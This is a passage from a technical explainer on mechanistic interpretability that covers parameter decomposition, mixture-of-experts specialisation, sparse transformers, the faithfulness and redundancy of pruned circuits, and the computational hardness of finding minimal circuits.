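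However, the decomposition had trained to match the model's final output, and the transcoders to match the output of each MLP. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared. They did this in three ways. In one, each transcoder received the original model's activations as its input. In another, it received activations that already contained the errors of the transcoders below it. They also trained transcoders one at a time, with the other MLPs left in place. For the transcoders that trained together, the table shows how much the loss rose in each test:

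| | Tested on original activations | Tested with errors passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best of these transcoders matched or beat the decomposition under the conditions they were trained for, but failed badly under the others. A transcoder that really imitated its MLP should do about equally well in both tests. The transcoders had probably learned to compensate for each other's errors. Those trained one at a time could not learn this and held up best across the tests, but the loss still rose by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four ran together. The decomposition's steadier results suggest that its parts reflect the original computation more closely, even though they do not give the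 most accurate reconstruction for a given number of parts.

The parts are not very reproducible. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from a different random start and matched each U and V vector with its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 for vectors before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good sets of mechanisms rather than one correct set. If so, 9,972 is the number of parts in one possible decomposition, not the number of circuits in the model.

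### Six parts or 150 for one word

The 205 subcomponents serve the whole output distribution at one position, and they also supply information to later positions. To explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importance values for that prediction alone. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for a small set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction, once with a search for worst-case removals and once with everything else simply switched off. The search led to a set of 150 subcomponents, and the simpler procedure to a set of six. These are the probabilities of "her" when the model runs with each set:

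| All other subcomponents | Set of 6 | Set of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| At random strength | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| At worst-case strength | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six form two paths that are easy to interpret. One carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects that "lost" is a verb that a pronoun may follow. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". For "The prince lost his crown", the researchers again found a set of six and a set of 160. The 160 share 95 subcomponents with the 150. When the model is run on "The princess lost" using only the six from the prince prompt, it predicts "his".

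The six are a very good circuit by the usual standard. Both sets recover the full model's top token, "her", but they give it a much higher probability than the full model does because they leave out the parts that favour other words.

A test on closing brackets gives more direct evidence that simple removal can hide parts that matter. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. When the researchers removed the relevant attention outputs of the second layer from the full model, the probability fell to 0.015. When they removed the same outputs from a reduced model with only the 158 subcomponents they had found for this prompt, the probability stayed close to 1. The reduced model no longer depended on that information because few competing parts were left. Someone who looked only at the reduced model would have concluded that the second layer's attention was irrelevant.

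Bushnaq and colleagues believe that this problem affects a large share of published circuits, since most researchers find them by removing everything else at once. If they are right, those circuits understate how much of a network takes part in a prediction (by a factor of 25 in this example). But the worst-case test puts the network into states it never reaches in normal use, so the larger set may include parts that matter only in those states. The bracket experiment is stronger evidence because it made the removal in the full model.

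The researchers connect the subcomponents in attribution graphs, as others had done with transcoder features, and acknowledge the graphs' limits. A graph records how strongly each part influenced the next on one input, but not the function that links them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The gradients behind the graph can also understate what removing a source would do. For example, when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes have almost no effect. A full explanation would have to describe how subcomponents combine in the nonlinear functions of the MLPs, which the researchers have only begun to study.

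Another limitation is how the method defines a single part. A mechanism may need several rank-one pieces in different matrices, and the researchers group these afterwards by how often they are important at the same position. This misses mechanisms that span several positions, such as a head that attends from one position to a token at another. They also have no general measure of how simple a part is, so they treat low rank and rare use as stand-ins.

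### Decomposing only what one kind of text needs

Much of the work comes from accounting for everything the model can do. Vigouroux and Sharkey developed a targeted version, presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, that identifies only the subcomponents a chosen set of inputs needs and leaves the rest of the weights in Δ.

The targeted method trains on two streams of text, because running the older method on the chosen inputs alone does not work well. Those inputs use only some of the directions in the model's activations, and the training leaves the parts arbitrary in all the others, so removing a part has unpredictable effects on different text. On the chosen inputs, the targeted method uses a search to weaken Δ and the unimportant subcomponents in ways chosen to do the most damage, so the important subcomponents have to reproduce the output by themselves.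 On ordinary text, Δ stays on and every active subcomponent adds to the penalty, which moves everything the chosen inputs don't need into Δ.

In the toy model with 100 functions, targeting three of them produced exactly three mechanisms. This took about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then applied the method to the four-layer language model. For the numpy and pandas prompts together, they found 77 subcomponents. Of these, 18 matched only subcomponents from a separate decomposition of the numpy prompt, 19 matched only those from the pandas prompt, 32 matched both and eight had no strong match. The full decomposition used 1,708 subcomponents for the same six tokens. They attribute the difference mainly to merging. If two mechanisms in the same matrix are always active together and in the same proportion in the chosen text, the method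 can't distinguish them from that text alone and may combine them into one subcomponent. The number of parts an input needs can therefore differ by a factor of 22 for the same model and the same words, depending on what other text was used to define the parts.

Their larger test was on CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The decomposition produced 1,638 subcomponents, of which about 90 were important at a time, and took about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition. When the model ran on these subcomponents alone, its KL divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language. It tended to predict "the" repeatedly on English text and "count" repeatedly on Python.

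With a divergence of 0.6, the CSS model is only a rough copy, but it shows that a model can keep much of one ability and lose the others with a sixth as many subcomponents as the full decomposition. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found no set of units that separated this cleanly when they pruned a model for Python, but they were deleting neurons and dimensions rather than subcomponents. The separation is still only partial, because many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also active on other text, so Vigouroux and Sharkey could not erase CSS alone by deleting them all. Instead, they deleted a few with narrow roles, such as predicting a unit like "px" after a number. This damaged the model's output on CSS but not on other languages.

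They also tried the two Python prompts on a model with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside the vocabulary table. The method found 248 subcomponents. Removing those specific to one prompt erased its completion, "np" or "pd", and changed the output on other text by a KL divergence of less than 0.01. The researchers then swapped the output vectors of two pairs of subcomponents. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and behaved almost as before on most other text. This is good evidence that the subcomponents are real, because the training had not optimised for such swaps and the researchers tried no other pairs. However, the test covered only two memorised phrases, which are about the easiest case for the method.

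The targeted method can also miss parts that duplicate each other. If either of two mechanisms is enough for the output, the penalty on importance favours keeping only one, and the other ends up in Δ. In a toy model that Vigouroux and Sharkey had trained to do the same copying task twice, the decomposition missed many of the relevant parts. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition, but not in the 12-layer model's decomposition.

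### The cost of larger models

The network that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, calculated from the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give. That is 19 times as many as the 28 million weights they decomposed. It was trained on about 13 billion tokens, and the original model on 52 billion. By the common estimate of six operations per weight per token, training it took about twice as much computation as training the original model. The repeated runs of the masked model took further computation.

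The researchers expect larger models to need a larger importance network, and deeper ones may need a longer search for worst-case removals. Several settings also need tuning for each new model, and language models have no known mechanisms to check the result against. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that fully decomposing a leading model would require several orders of magnitude more scale. Their 12-layer model is about the size of GPT-2 small, and Llama 3.1 8B is nearly a hundred times larger.

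Sharkey is an author of all four papers on these methods, so the results come from the people who developed them. An independent test would be most useful on a model with billions of weights. It could show whether the number of important subcomponents levels off as the model grows, and whether the gap in loss closes when the decomposition is allowed to keep more subcomponents.

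## Models built to use few parts on each input

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for rarely needed parts in a model that wasn't trained to have them. They can instead impose sparsity during training, so that the model has to work with few experts, few active neurons or few connections.

### Routing each token to a few experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are small MLPs that replace the single MLP of a layer. This has become the dominant way to build larger language models, according to Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*. The layer processes a token's vector x in four steps:

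1. The router computes a score for every expert from x.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It turns their scores into positive weights g, which in many models add up to 1.
4. The selected experts run, and the layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs, Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), to the residual stream.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. A softmax over the two highest scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x). The router chooses before any expert runs, so the model never computes the other two experts. By contrast, the searches for small subgraphs in dense models had to run the whole model first.

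Qwen3-30B-A3B, which several of the studies below examine, has 48 layers of 128 experts and selects eight per layer for each token, or 6.25 per cent. It uses a larger share of its parameters, about 3 billion of 30 billion, because every token also uses the attention weights and other parts outside the experts. The largest models use a smaller share of their parameters on each token. Kimi K2 uses about 3.2 per cent, and Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, uses 49 billion of 1.05 trillion, or about 4.7 per cent.

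These shares are design choices and do not measure how much of the model a token needs. The same number of experts runs for an easy token as for a hard one, and some of those experts may contribute very little. Like the shares of active neurons, these shares also cover only one token at a time. If 50 tokens were routed independently in Qwen3-30B-A3B, together they would use 96 per cent of a layer's experts.

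### How loss depends on the active share

In these models, the estimate of six training operations per parameter per token applies only to active parameters. A budget of 6 × 10²¹ operations covers 100 billion tokens with 10 billion active parameters, or 200 billion tokens with 5 billion. Inactive parameters add almost no arithmetic, so a sparser model can have more parameters in total and still train on more text with the same budget.

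*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports that this trade pays off. At every compute budget tested, loss fell as sparsity rose, while the best total size grew and the best number of active parameters shrank. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in new training runs at five budgets. It fits the loss with

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e,

where N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and S the sparsity, which rises as the active share falls. The first two terms are the usual ones for dense models. The third depends on sparsity alone, and the fourth lets the effect of sparsity vary with the model's size. Neither study found a best active share at fixed compute, since in both the lowest losses came from the sparsest models.

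*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports an optimal share of parameters to activate on each input, for a fixed total size and ignoring the extra computation that a larger share requires. Its fitted law puts this share at 40 per cent for a model with 30 billion parameters and 22 per cent for one with 671 billion. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates only a quarter of the share that the law predicts would give the lowest loss. Near this optimum, raising the share reduces loss very little but still adds computation, so the paper recommends a range that extends well below it.

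The two kinds of result are consistent because using more of a given model on each token improves it up to an optimum, but using the same compute for a larger, sparser model helps more. Counting only arithmetic leaves out the memory that inactive parameters take up. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that there is also an optimal way to divide compute between experts and attention when total compute and sparsity are fixed. The best share for the experts grew with total compute.

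This is strong evidence that a good model can run on a small share of its parameters per token if it is trained to, but not that a dense model already does so. The router and the experts are trained together, and each expert learns only from the tokens it receives, but nothing in ordinary training sorts a dense model's neurons into groups that can be skipped.

### Whether an expert is a skill

If each expert had one recognisable skill, the list of experts selected for a token would briefly describe what the model does with it. Researchers disagree about how close experts come to having one skill each, partly because their studies use different measures.

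*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most sceptical account of whether experts specialise. Wang and colleagues sorted the questions of the MMLU exam into nine fields and recorded how much weight the routers of three models gave to each expert. In the layers they highlight, two to five experts ranked near the top in almost every field and together took between 30 and 70.5 per cent of the routing weight. One of the models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, had such a group even though its developers had added two shared experts that run on every token so that the other 64 could specialise. Blocking the top-ranked group in a single layer reduced the share of correct answers from 39 per cent to 12, 9 or 3 per cent, depending on the layer.

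However, the researchers normally read the router at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever the subject, so the router may have been responding to the format. They also found that words such as "the" and "which" went to the same experts in several fields, which fits routing by token. They did not block equally active experts outside the group for comparison, so the drop in accuracy may only show that a layer performs worse when it loses its most heavily weighted experts.

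Herbst and colleagues conclude instead that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They based this on a language model's descriptions of hundreds of experts, which it wrote from the text on which each expert had the most effect. They also tested how well a single neuron's activation reveals one of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech. Neurons inside experts did better than neurons in dense models, and the advantage was larger in models that select a smaller share of their experts. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but only 1 billion active, did better than a dense model with 7 billion parameters from the same family.

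That comparison favours the experts in two ways. The researchers tested an expert's neurons only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. They also reported the best result for each concept, chosen from the layers in a dense model but from 1,024 experts in OLMoE (16 layers of 64).

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured what experts contribute instead of how often the router selects them. They trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features each on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A layer's output is a weighted sum over experts, and a feature's activation is a weighted sum of that output's entries plus a constant, so each activation splits exactly into one part from each expert plus the constant. In layer 30, the expert with the largest routing weight received 23 per cent of the weight on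 average, but the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51 per cent of the positive contributions.

They then linked an expert to a feature if it supplied at least a fifth of the feature's activation, averaged over a large body of text. Between 85 and 93 per cent of features had only one or two such experts. The feature descriptions show that experts specialise more narrowly than by broad subject. For example, one expert is mainly linked to features for Java and another to features for web pages, and geometry has a different expert from arithmetic and polynomials. The ten experts with the most links held at most 30 per cent of all links, so it is unlikely that a handful of experts supply most of the features. But features may have so few experts partly because the dictionary is large. Large dictionaries favour narrow features, which are more likely to come from a single expert.

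Even on this evidence, an expert is a large collection of parts rather than a single circuit. The published percentages imply that an average expert in layer 30 is a main source of about 9,000 features. When the model runs a "Java expert" on a token, some of that expert's parts may be irrelevant to the token.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* explains how experts can look both specialised and mixed. For each kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code, the researchers selected the 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. Between 66 and 83 per cent of the neurons selected for only one kind of text were in the 13 to 23 per cent of experts where that kind was over-represented. The router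 tended to select these experts for the matching text, but they also held neurons for other kinds, so the specialised unit seems to be smaller than an expert.

### Keeping all but a few neurons silent

A smaller unit is the neuron. *Sparse Transformer* describes 35 five-layer models trained on simple children's stories. In most of them, each MLP keeps only its K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In the main model K is 8 and each MLP has 8,192 neurons, so the active fraction is about one neuron in 1,000 per token. The loss across all the models roughly follows

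L = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015,

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by the width of the residual stream. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the MLPs about 2.3 times as wide cancels this.

An automated test suggests that these neurons are much easier to understand. A language model wrote a description of each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on new examples. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to give the predicted token at least 95 per cent of its original probability, and the median number needed was 12.

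The sparse model needs 8,192 neurons per layer to match the loss of a dense model with 1,024. It must compute all 8,192 activations to find the top eight, so its MLPs do about four times as much arithmetic as those of the dense model. Attention remains dense and is not included in the small circuits. Some other architectures restrict attention to a subset of earlier positions, but they are designed to save computation, not to make the model easier to explain.

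### Forcing most weights to zero

*Sparse Transformer* limits how many neurons fire but not how many others each neuron connects to. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, limits the connections. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They started with all weights in use and gradually reduced the number, over the first half of training in most runs. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. The models also keep only a quarter of the activations at each point where a component reads or writes.

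A weight-sparse model uses the same nonzero weights for every token. A mixture of experts instead selects different experts for different tokens, and nearly all of each expert's weights are nonzero. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that sparse weights are a simple way to ensure that features have few interactions, without the cross-talk that comes from storing circuits on top of each other.

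To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, for example whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a place where a component reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. The pruning works like Edge Pruning, but it removes nodes instead of connections and aims for a low loss on the task instead of a match with the full model's output. It uses mean ablation, averaging over the training text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The pruned models were often badly calibrated, so the researchers rescaled and shifted the final logits.

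At equal task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were also necessary, since removing them severely damaged its performance on the task.

### A circuit with nine connections

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges, few enough to describe completely:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
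2. In a later layer, one attention head uses the first signal to decide where to look. What the last token contributes to this decision is practically constant, so the head attends to the opening mark wherever it is.
3. The head copies the second signal to the last position, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that the task needs. Tracing all 41 would be feasible, so the researchers hope people could find such a circuit without choosing a task first. In most dense models, comparable components would have thousands of connections.

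A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the whole context and compares the average with a threshold. If this description is right, a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list twice, and a long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it only once. The full model made both errors, and long nested lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's size because they concern inputs that weren't used to fit the pruning.

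Other circuits were harder to explain. In the one that tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, attention first copies the variable's name and later uses it to look up the type. The researchers could explain these two main steps, but not every node.

### The cost, and an attempt to reach dense models

In a model of fixed size, removing more weights gave smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and a lower loss. The sparse models are hard to scale up because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, in both training and use. Part of the reason is that their scattered weights do not form the dense blocks of numbers that graphics processors handle fastest. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion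 outside the units built for them.

The researchers doubt that models of this kind will ever match the leading ones. They also had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge a year later.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two approaches: training sparse models more efficiently, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. It reports early work on the second, in which a sparse model is trained together with "bridges" that translate a fixed dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back before every attention and MLP component. Training also penalises any difference between the dense model's output and that of hybrids whose earlier layers come from one model and later layers from the other.

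The test used a dense model with four layers. The researchers found the node in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed its activation from "double" to "single", and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second experiment, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, worked less well. These results suggest that the dense model has a direction for the same property. They do not show that it computes the property with a similarly small circuit, because the bridge only translates activations, and the two models may compute those activations differently.

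### Whether the small circuits match the model

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights without choosing a task. They set a weight in an MLP to zero, recorded the positions where the predictions changed, and asked a language model for a rule that describes those positions. To test the rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. They counted a rule as good if this restored at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, switching the weight on everywhere else restored at most 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half of all positions.

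| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

Some weights in sparse models matter only in a recognisable kind of context. But about 85 to 90 per cent of the surviving weights had no reliable rule for when they mattered, even though these models were built to be understood.

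A more serious doubt is whether pruned circuits show how the full model works. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then pruned a model for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95 per cent of these right, although there was no reason for the full model to have learned such a rule. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

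Normalisation can give a strong effect to a few nodes that push only weakly in the right direction, because pruning shrinks the vector that reaches the end of the network and the last normalisation step enlarges it again. When Drori held the normalisation scaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

Pruning also changed what the nodes did. In one circuit, a node was active for female names after pruning but for male names in the full model. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The circuits were fitted only to sentences with a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong.

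Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, though he thinks mean ablation, which OpenAI used, might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, choosing between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. He regards his results as evidence against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights. But they mean that the sixteenfold difference in size is between the smallest circuits that can do a task, which may not be the circuits the models use.

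## Why one output can have several sufficient circuits

Even when a pruned circuit works the way the full model does, it may be only one of several sets of units that are each sufficient for the same output.

### Two identical detectors

A network with one input, u, and two identical neurons shows the difficulty:

h₁ = ReLU(u), h₂ = ReLU(u), y = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

The minimum caps the output at 1, so the network computes a logical OR of the two neurons' activations. When u = 1, both neurons have an activation of 1, and either one alone is enough to make y equal 1.

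| Neurons set to zero | Output y |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| h₁ | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

Suppose either of two neurons can produce the output by itself, so neither is necessary. There are then two smallest sufficient circuits, each consisting of one neuron, and they don't overlap. Removing either neuron alone has no effect, even though the two together produce the entire output. A search that kept only neurons with a measurable effect when removed alone would therefore return an empty circuit.

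Longer computations can have many more sufficient circuits. If a computation has ten steps in a row and the network has two interchangeable active units for each step, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, smallest sufficient circuits. Two of them picked at random share about five of their ten units. The active fraction is 100 per cent when counting all active units, 50 per cent when counting only the units in one smallest sufficient circuit, and 0 per cent when counting only units that are individually necessary.

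### Later layers that compensate

Removing h₁ from the OR network doesn't change h₂'s activation, but removing one part of a language model can change what later parts do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts.

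They compared two effects on the logit of the model's top token. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit when every other output stays fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the later layers are free to respond. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller, even though later layers also lose information they use, which should make it larger. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. In the examples the researchers examined closely, one later attention layer raised the same token's logit more than usual, and late MLPs that normally lower it did so less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

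Only some of this compensation comes from a substitute. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3, which is the pair's net contribution. No other unit has replaced the head. But if a second head adds 0.7 only when the first is missing, there may be another sufficient circuit that uses the second head.

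Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average but varied enormously between tokens, from almost none to more than the head's original effect, in which case the model did better without the head. The neurons that compensated also varied. For one head in Pythia-160M, they took the tokens with the most self-repair and listed the ten last-layer neurons that compensated most on each. No neuron was listed for more than 16 per cent of those tokens.

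Some of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Removing a head usually shortens the final residual vector, and the last normalisation step then enlarges what remains, as it did in Drori's pruned circuits. If this step divides by a scale of S in the full model and S′ without the head, and nothing else reacts, the logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δ(direct effect).

For example, if the logit is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 per cent change in scale therefore offsets 38 per cent of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest. They call this a rough indication, and elsewhere they give the 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

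How a head is removed also matters here. For one head, the scale shrank on 91 per cent of such tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. Some apparent redundancy may therefore be a side effect of putting the model into a state it never reaches in normal use.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

In a very small network, researchers can test every candidate circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections deleted, and 85 gave the right answer on all the test data. They did not require a circuit to be minimal, so one of these circuits can contain another, and there are fewer than 85 real alternatives.

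They also found an average of 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR. With a threshold of 1.5, it computes AND. Both readings fit the activations perfectly, but they lead to different accounts of what the next layer does.

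When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models have to learn many tasks, so the same effect may reduce the number in them. But none of the networks tested had just one explanation of this kind. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 sufficient circuits.

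### Nearly separate circuits in language models

Nobody can test every subnetwork of a language model, but researchers can search for circuits that differ from one another. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* for the name task in GPT-2 small, where the model has to prefer "Mary" to "John". They used a learned mask similar to Edge Pruning's, but set removed edges to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty on reusing its edges.

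The two most different circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, or 3.6 and 4.0 per cent of the total. Both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, which is 4.1 per cent of all the distinct edges in the two circuits combined. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. The circuits overlapped much more in their nodes, with 64 per cent of their heads and MLPs in common, so they differ mostly in how they route information between the same components.

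When Chen and colleagues deleted all the edges of one of the two circuits from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though more than nine tenths of the other circuit's edges remained. The circuits are therefore not a pair of identical detectors, since removing one would then leave the other working. Either the few shared edges are very important, or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of the second circuit. The search had also rewarded circuits whose removal does damage.

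The share of edges involved in this single task depends on how we count them. Over 20 searches, the circuits averaged 929 edges, or 2.9 per cent of the total. Only 11 edges (0.03 per cent) were in every circuit, while 7,382 (23 per cent) were in at least one.

With only those 11 edges, the model still chose the right name more than 90 per cent of the time, and with a chain of just three of them it managed 87 per cent. No single edge in the chain was essential, since removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy above 99 per cent. Removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent, which is well below chance, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong name rather than guessing. Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits without any of the three edges. They found good ones for each order of the names separately, but none that worked for both.

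The task allows many sufficient circuits because the answer depends only on which of two logits is larger, and many different sums of small contributions have the same sign. Chen and colleagues prove that, in networks whose edges contribute roughly additively, some edge sets with little overlap must lead to the same choice when the number of possible sets is large enough.

Different circuits may also be different samples of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports on 75 circuits extracted from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to copy a word from an earlier sequence of random words, using sets of words that ranged from rare to common. Circuits for rare words were larger and had different edges from those for common words. Yet edges found with words of one frequency also helped with the others, and a core that most conditions shared recovered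 at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Repeated searches on words of the same frequency also gave different circuits, so much of the variety came from the search. The same tests did detect a difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules, which makes it more convincing that they found no separate mechanisms in the Pythia models.

In somewhat larger models, with about 2 to 4 billion weights, the method used to find a circuit can affect which units it contains more than the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two ways of scoring heads and MLPs by their estimated effect. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. According to *Many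 Circuits, One Mechanism*, later work by Méloux and colleagues also found that gradient-based scores vary widely from one input to another.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Méloux and colleagues cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the computational complexity of circuit discovery, and take its results as a sign that interpretability may have fundamental limits. A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose an output appears only if six conditions hold, and each of five detectors can establish some of them:

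| Detector | Conditions it establishes |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 4 |
| D | 2, 5 |
| E | 3, 6 |

Detectors A and B together are enough, and so are C, D and E together. A search that starts with all five and tries to delete each in alphabetical order removes A and B, then has to keep the other three. In reverse order, it keeps only A and B. Both results are minimal, because neither can lose another detector and still be enough, but only the second is the smallest. Order also matters in practice. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC, a standard method that deletes edges one at a time, and got quite different circuits when they changed only the order in which it visited the heads of each layer.

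Choosing the fewest detectors that cover every condition is a classic problem called set cover. It is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Trying every subset of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small would take about 2 × 10⁴³ runs. Other versions of the search are much easier. With n units that one can remove, the difficulty is as follows:

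| Problem | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Check that a given set is sufficient for one input | One run |
| Find a sufficient set with at least one unit it cannot lose | About log₂ n runs (8 for 144 heads) |
| Find a sufficient set that cannot lose any single unit | At most n(n + 1)/2 runs (10,440 for 144 heads) |
| Find the smallest sufficient set for one input | NP-hard |
| Check that a given set is sufficient for every possible input | No efficient general method known |

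The method in the second row removes units in a fixed order and repeatedly halves the range in which the output must first change. The resulting set may still be very large. The last row is difficult because there are so many possible inputs. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ sequences.

In networks like the one with five detectors, where extra units never do harm, a search can approximate the smallest sufficient set by repeatedly adding the detector that covers the most remaining conditions. The resulting set is at most about 1 + ln m times the smallest size, where m is the number of conditions. For a thousand conditions that is a factor of about eight, and no efficient method can guarantee a much smaller factor unless P = NP. The bound no longer holds if units can cancel each other, like the pair that added 5 and −5 to a logit. A search that deletes one unit at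 a time keeps both members of that pair.

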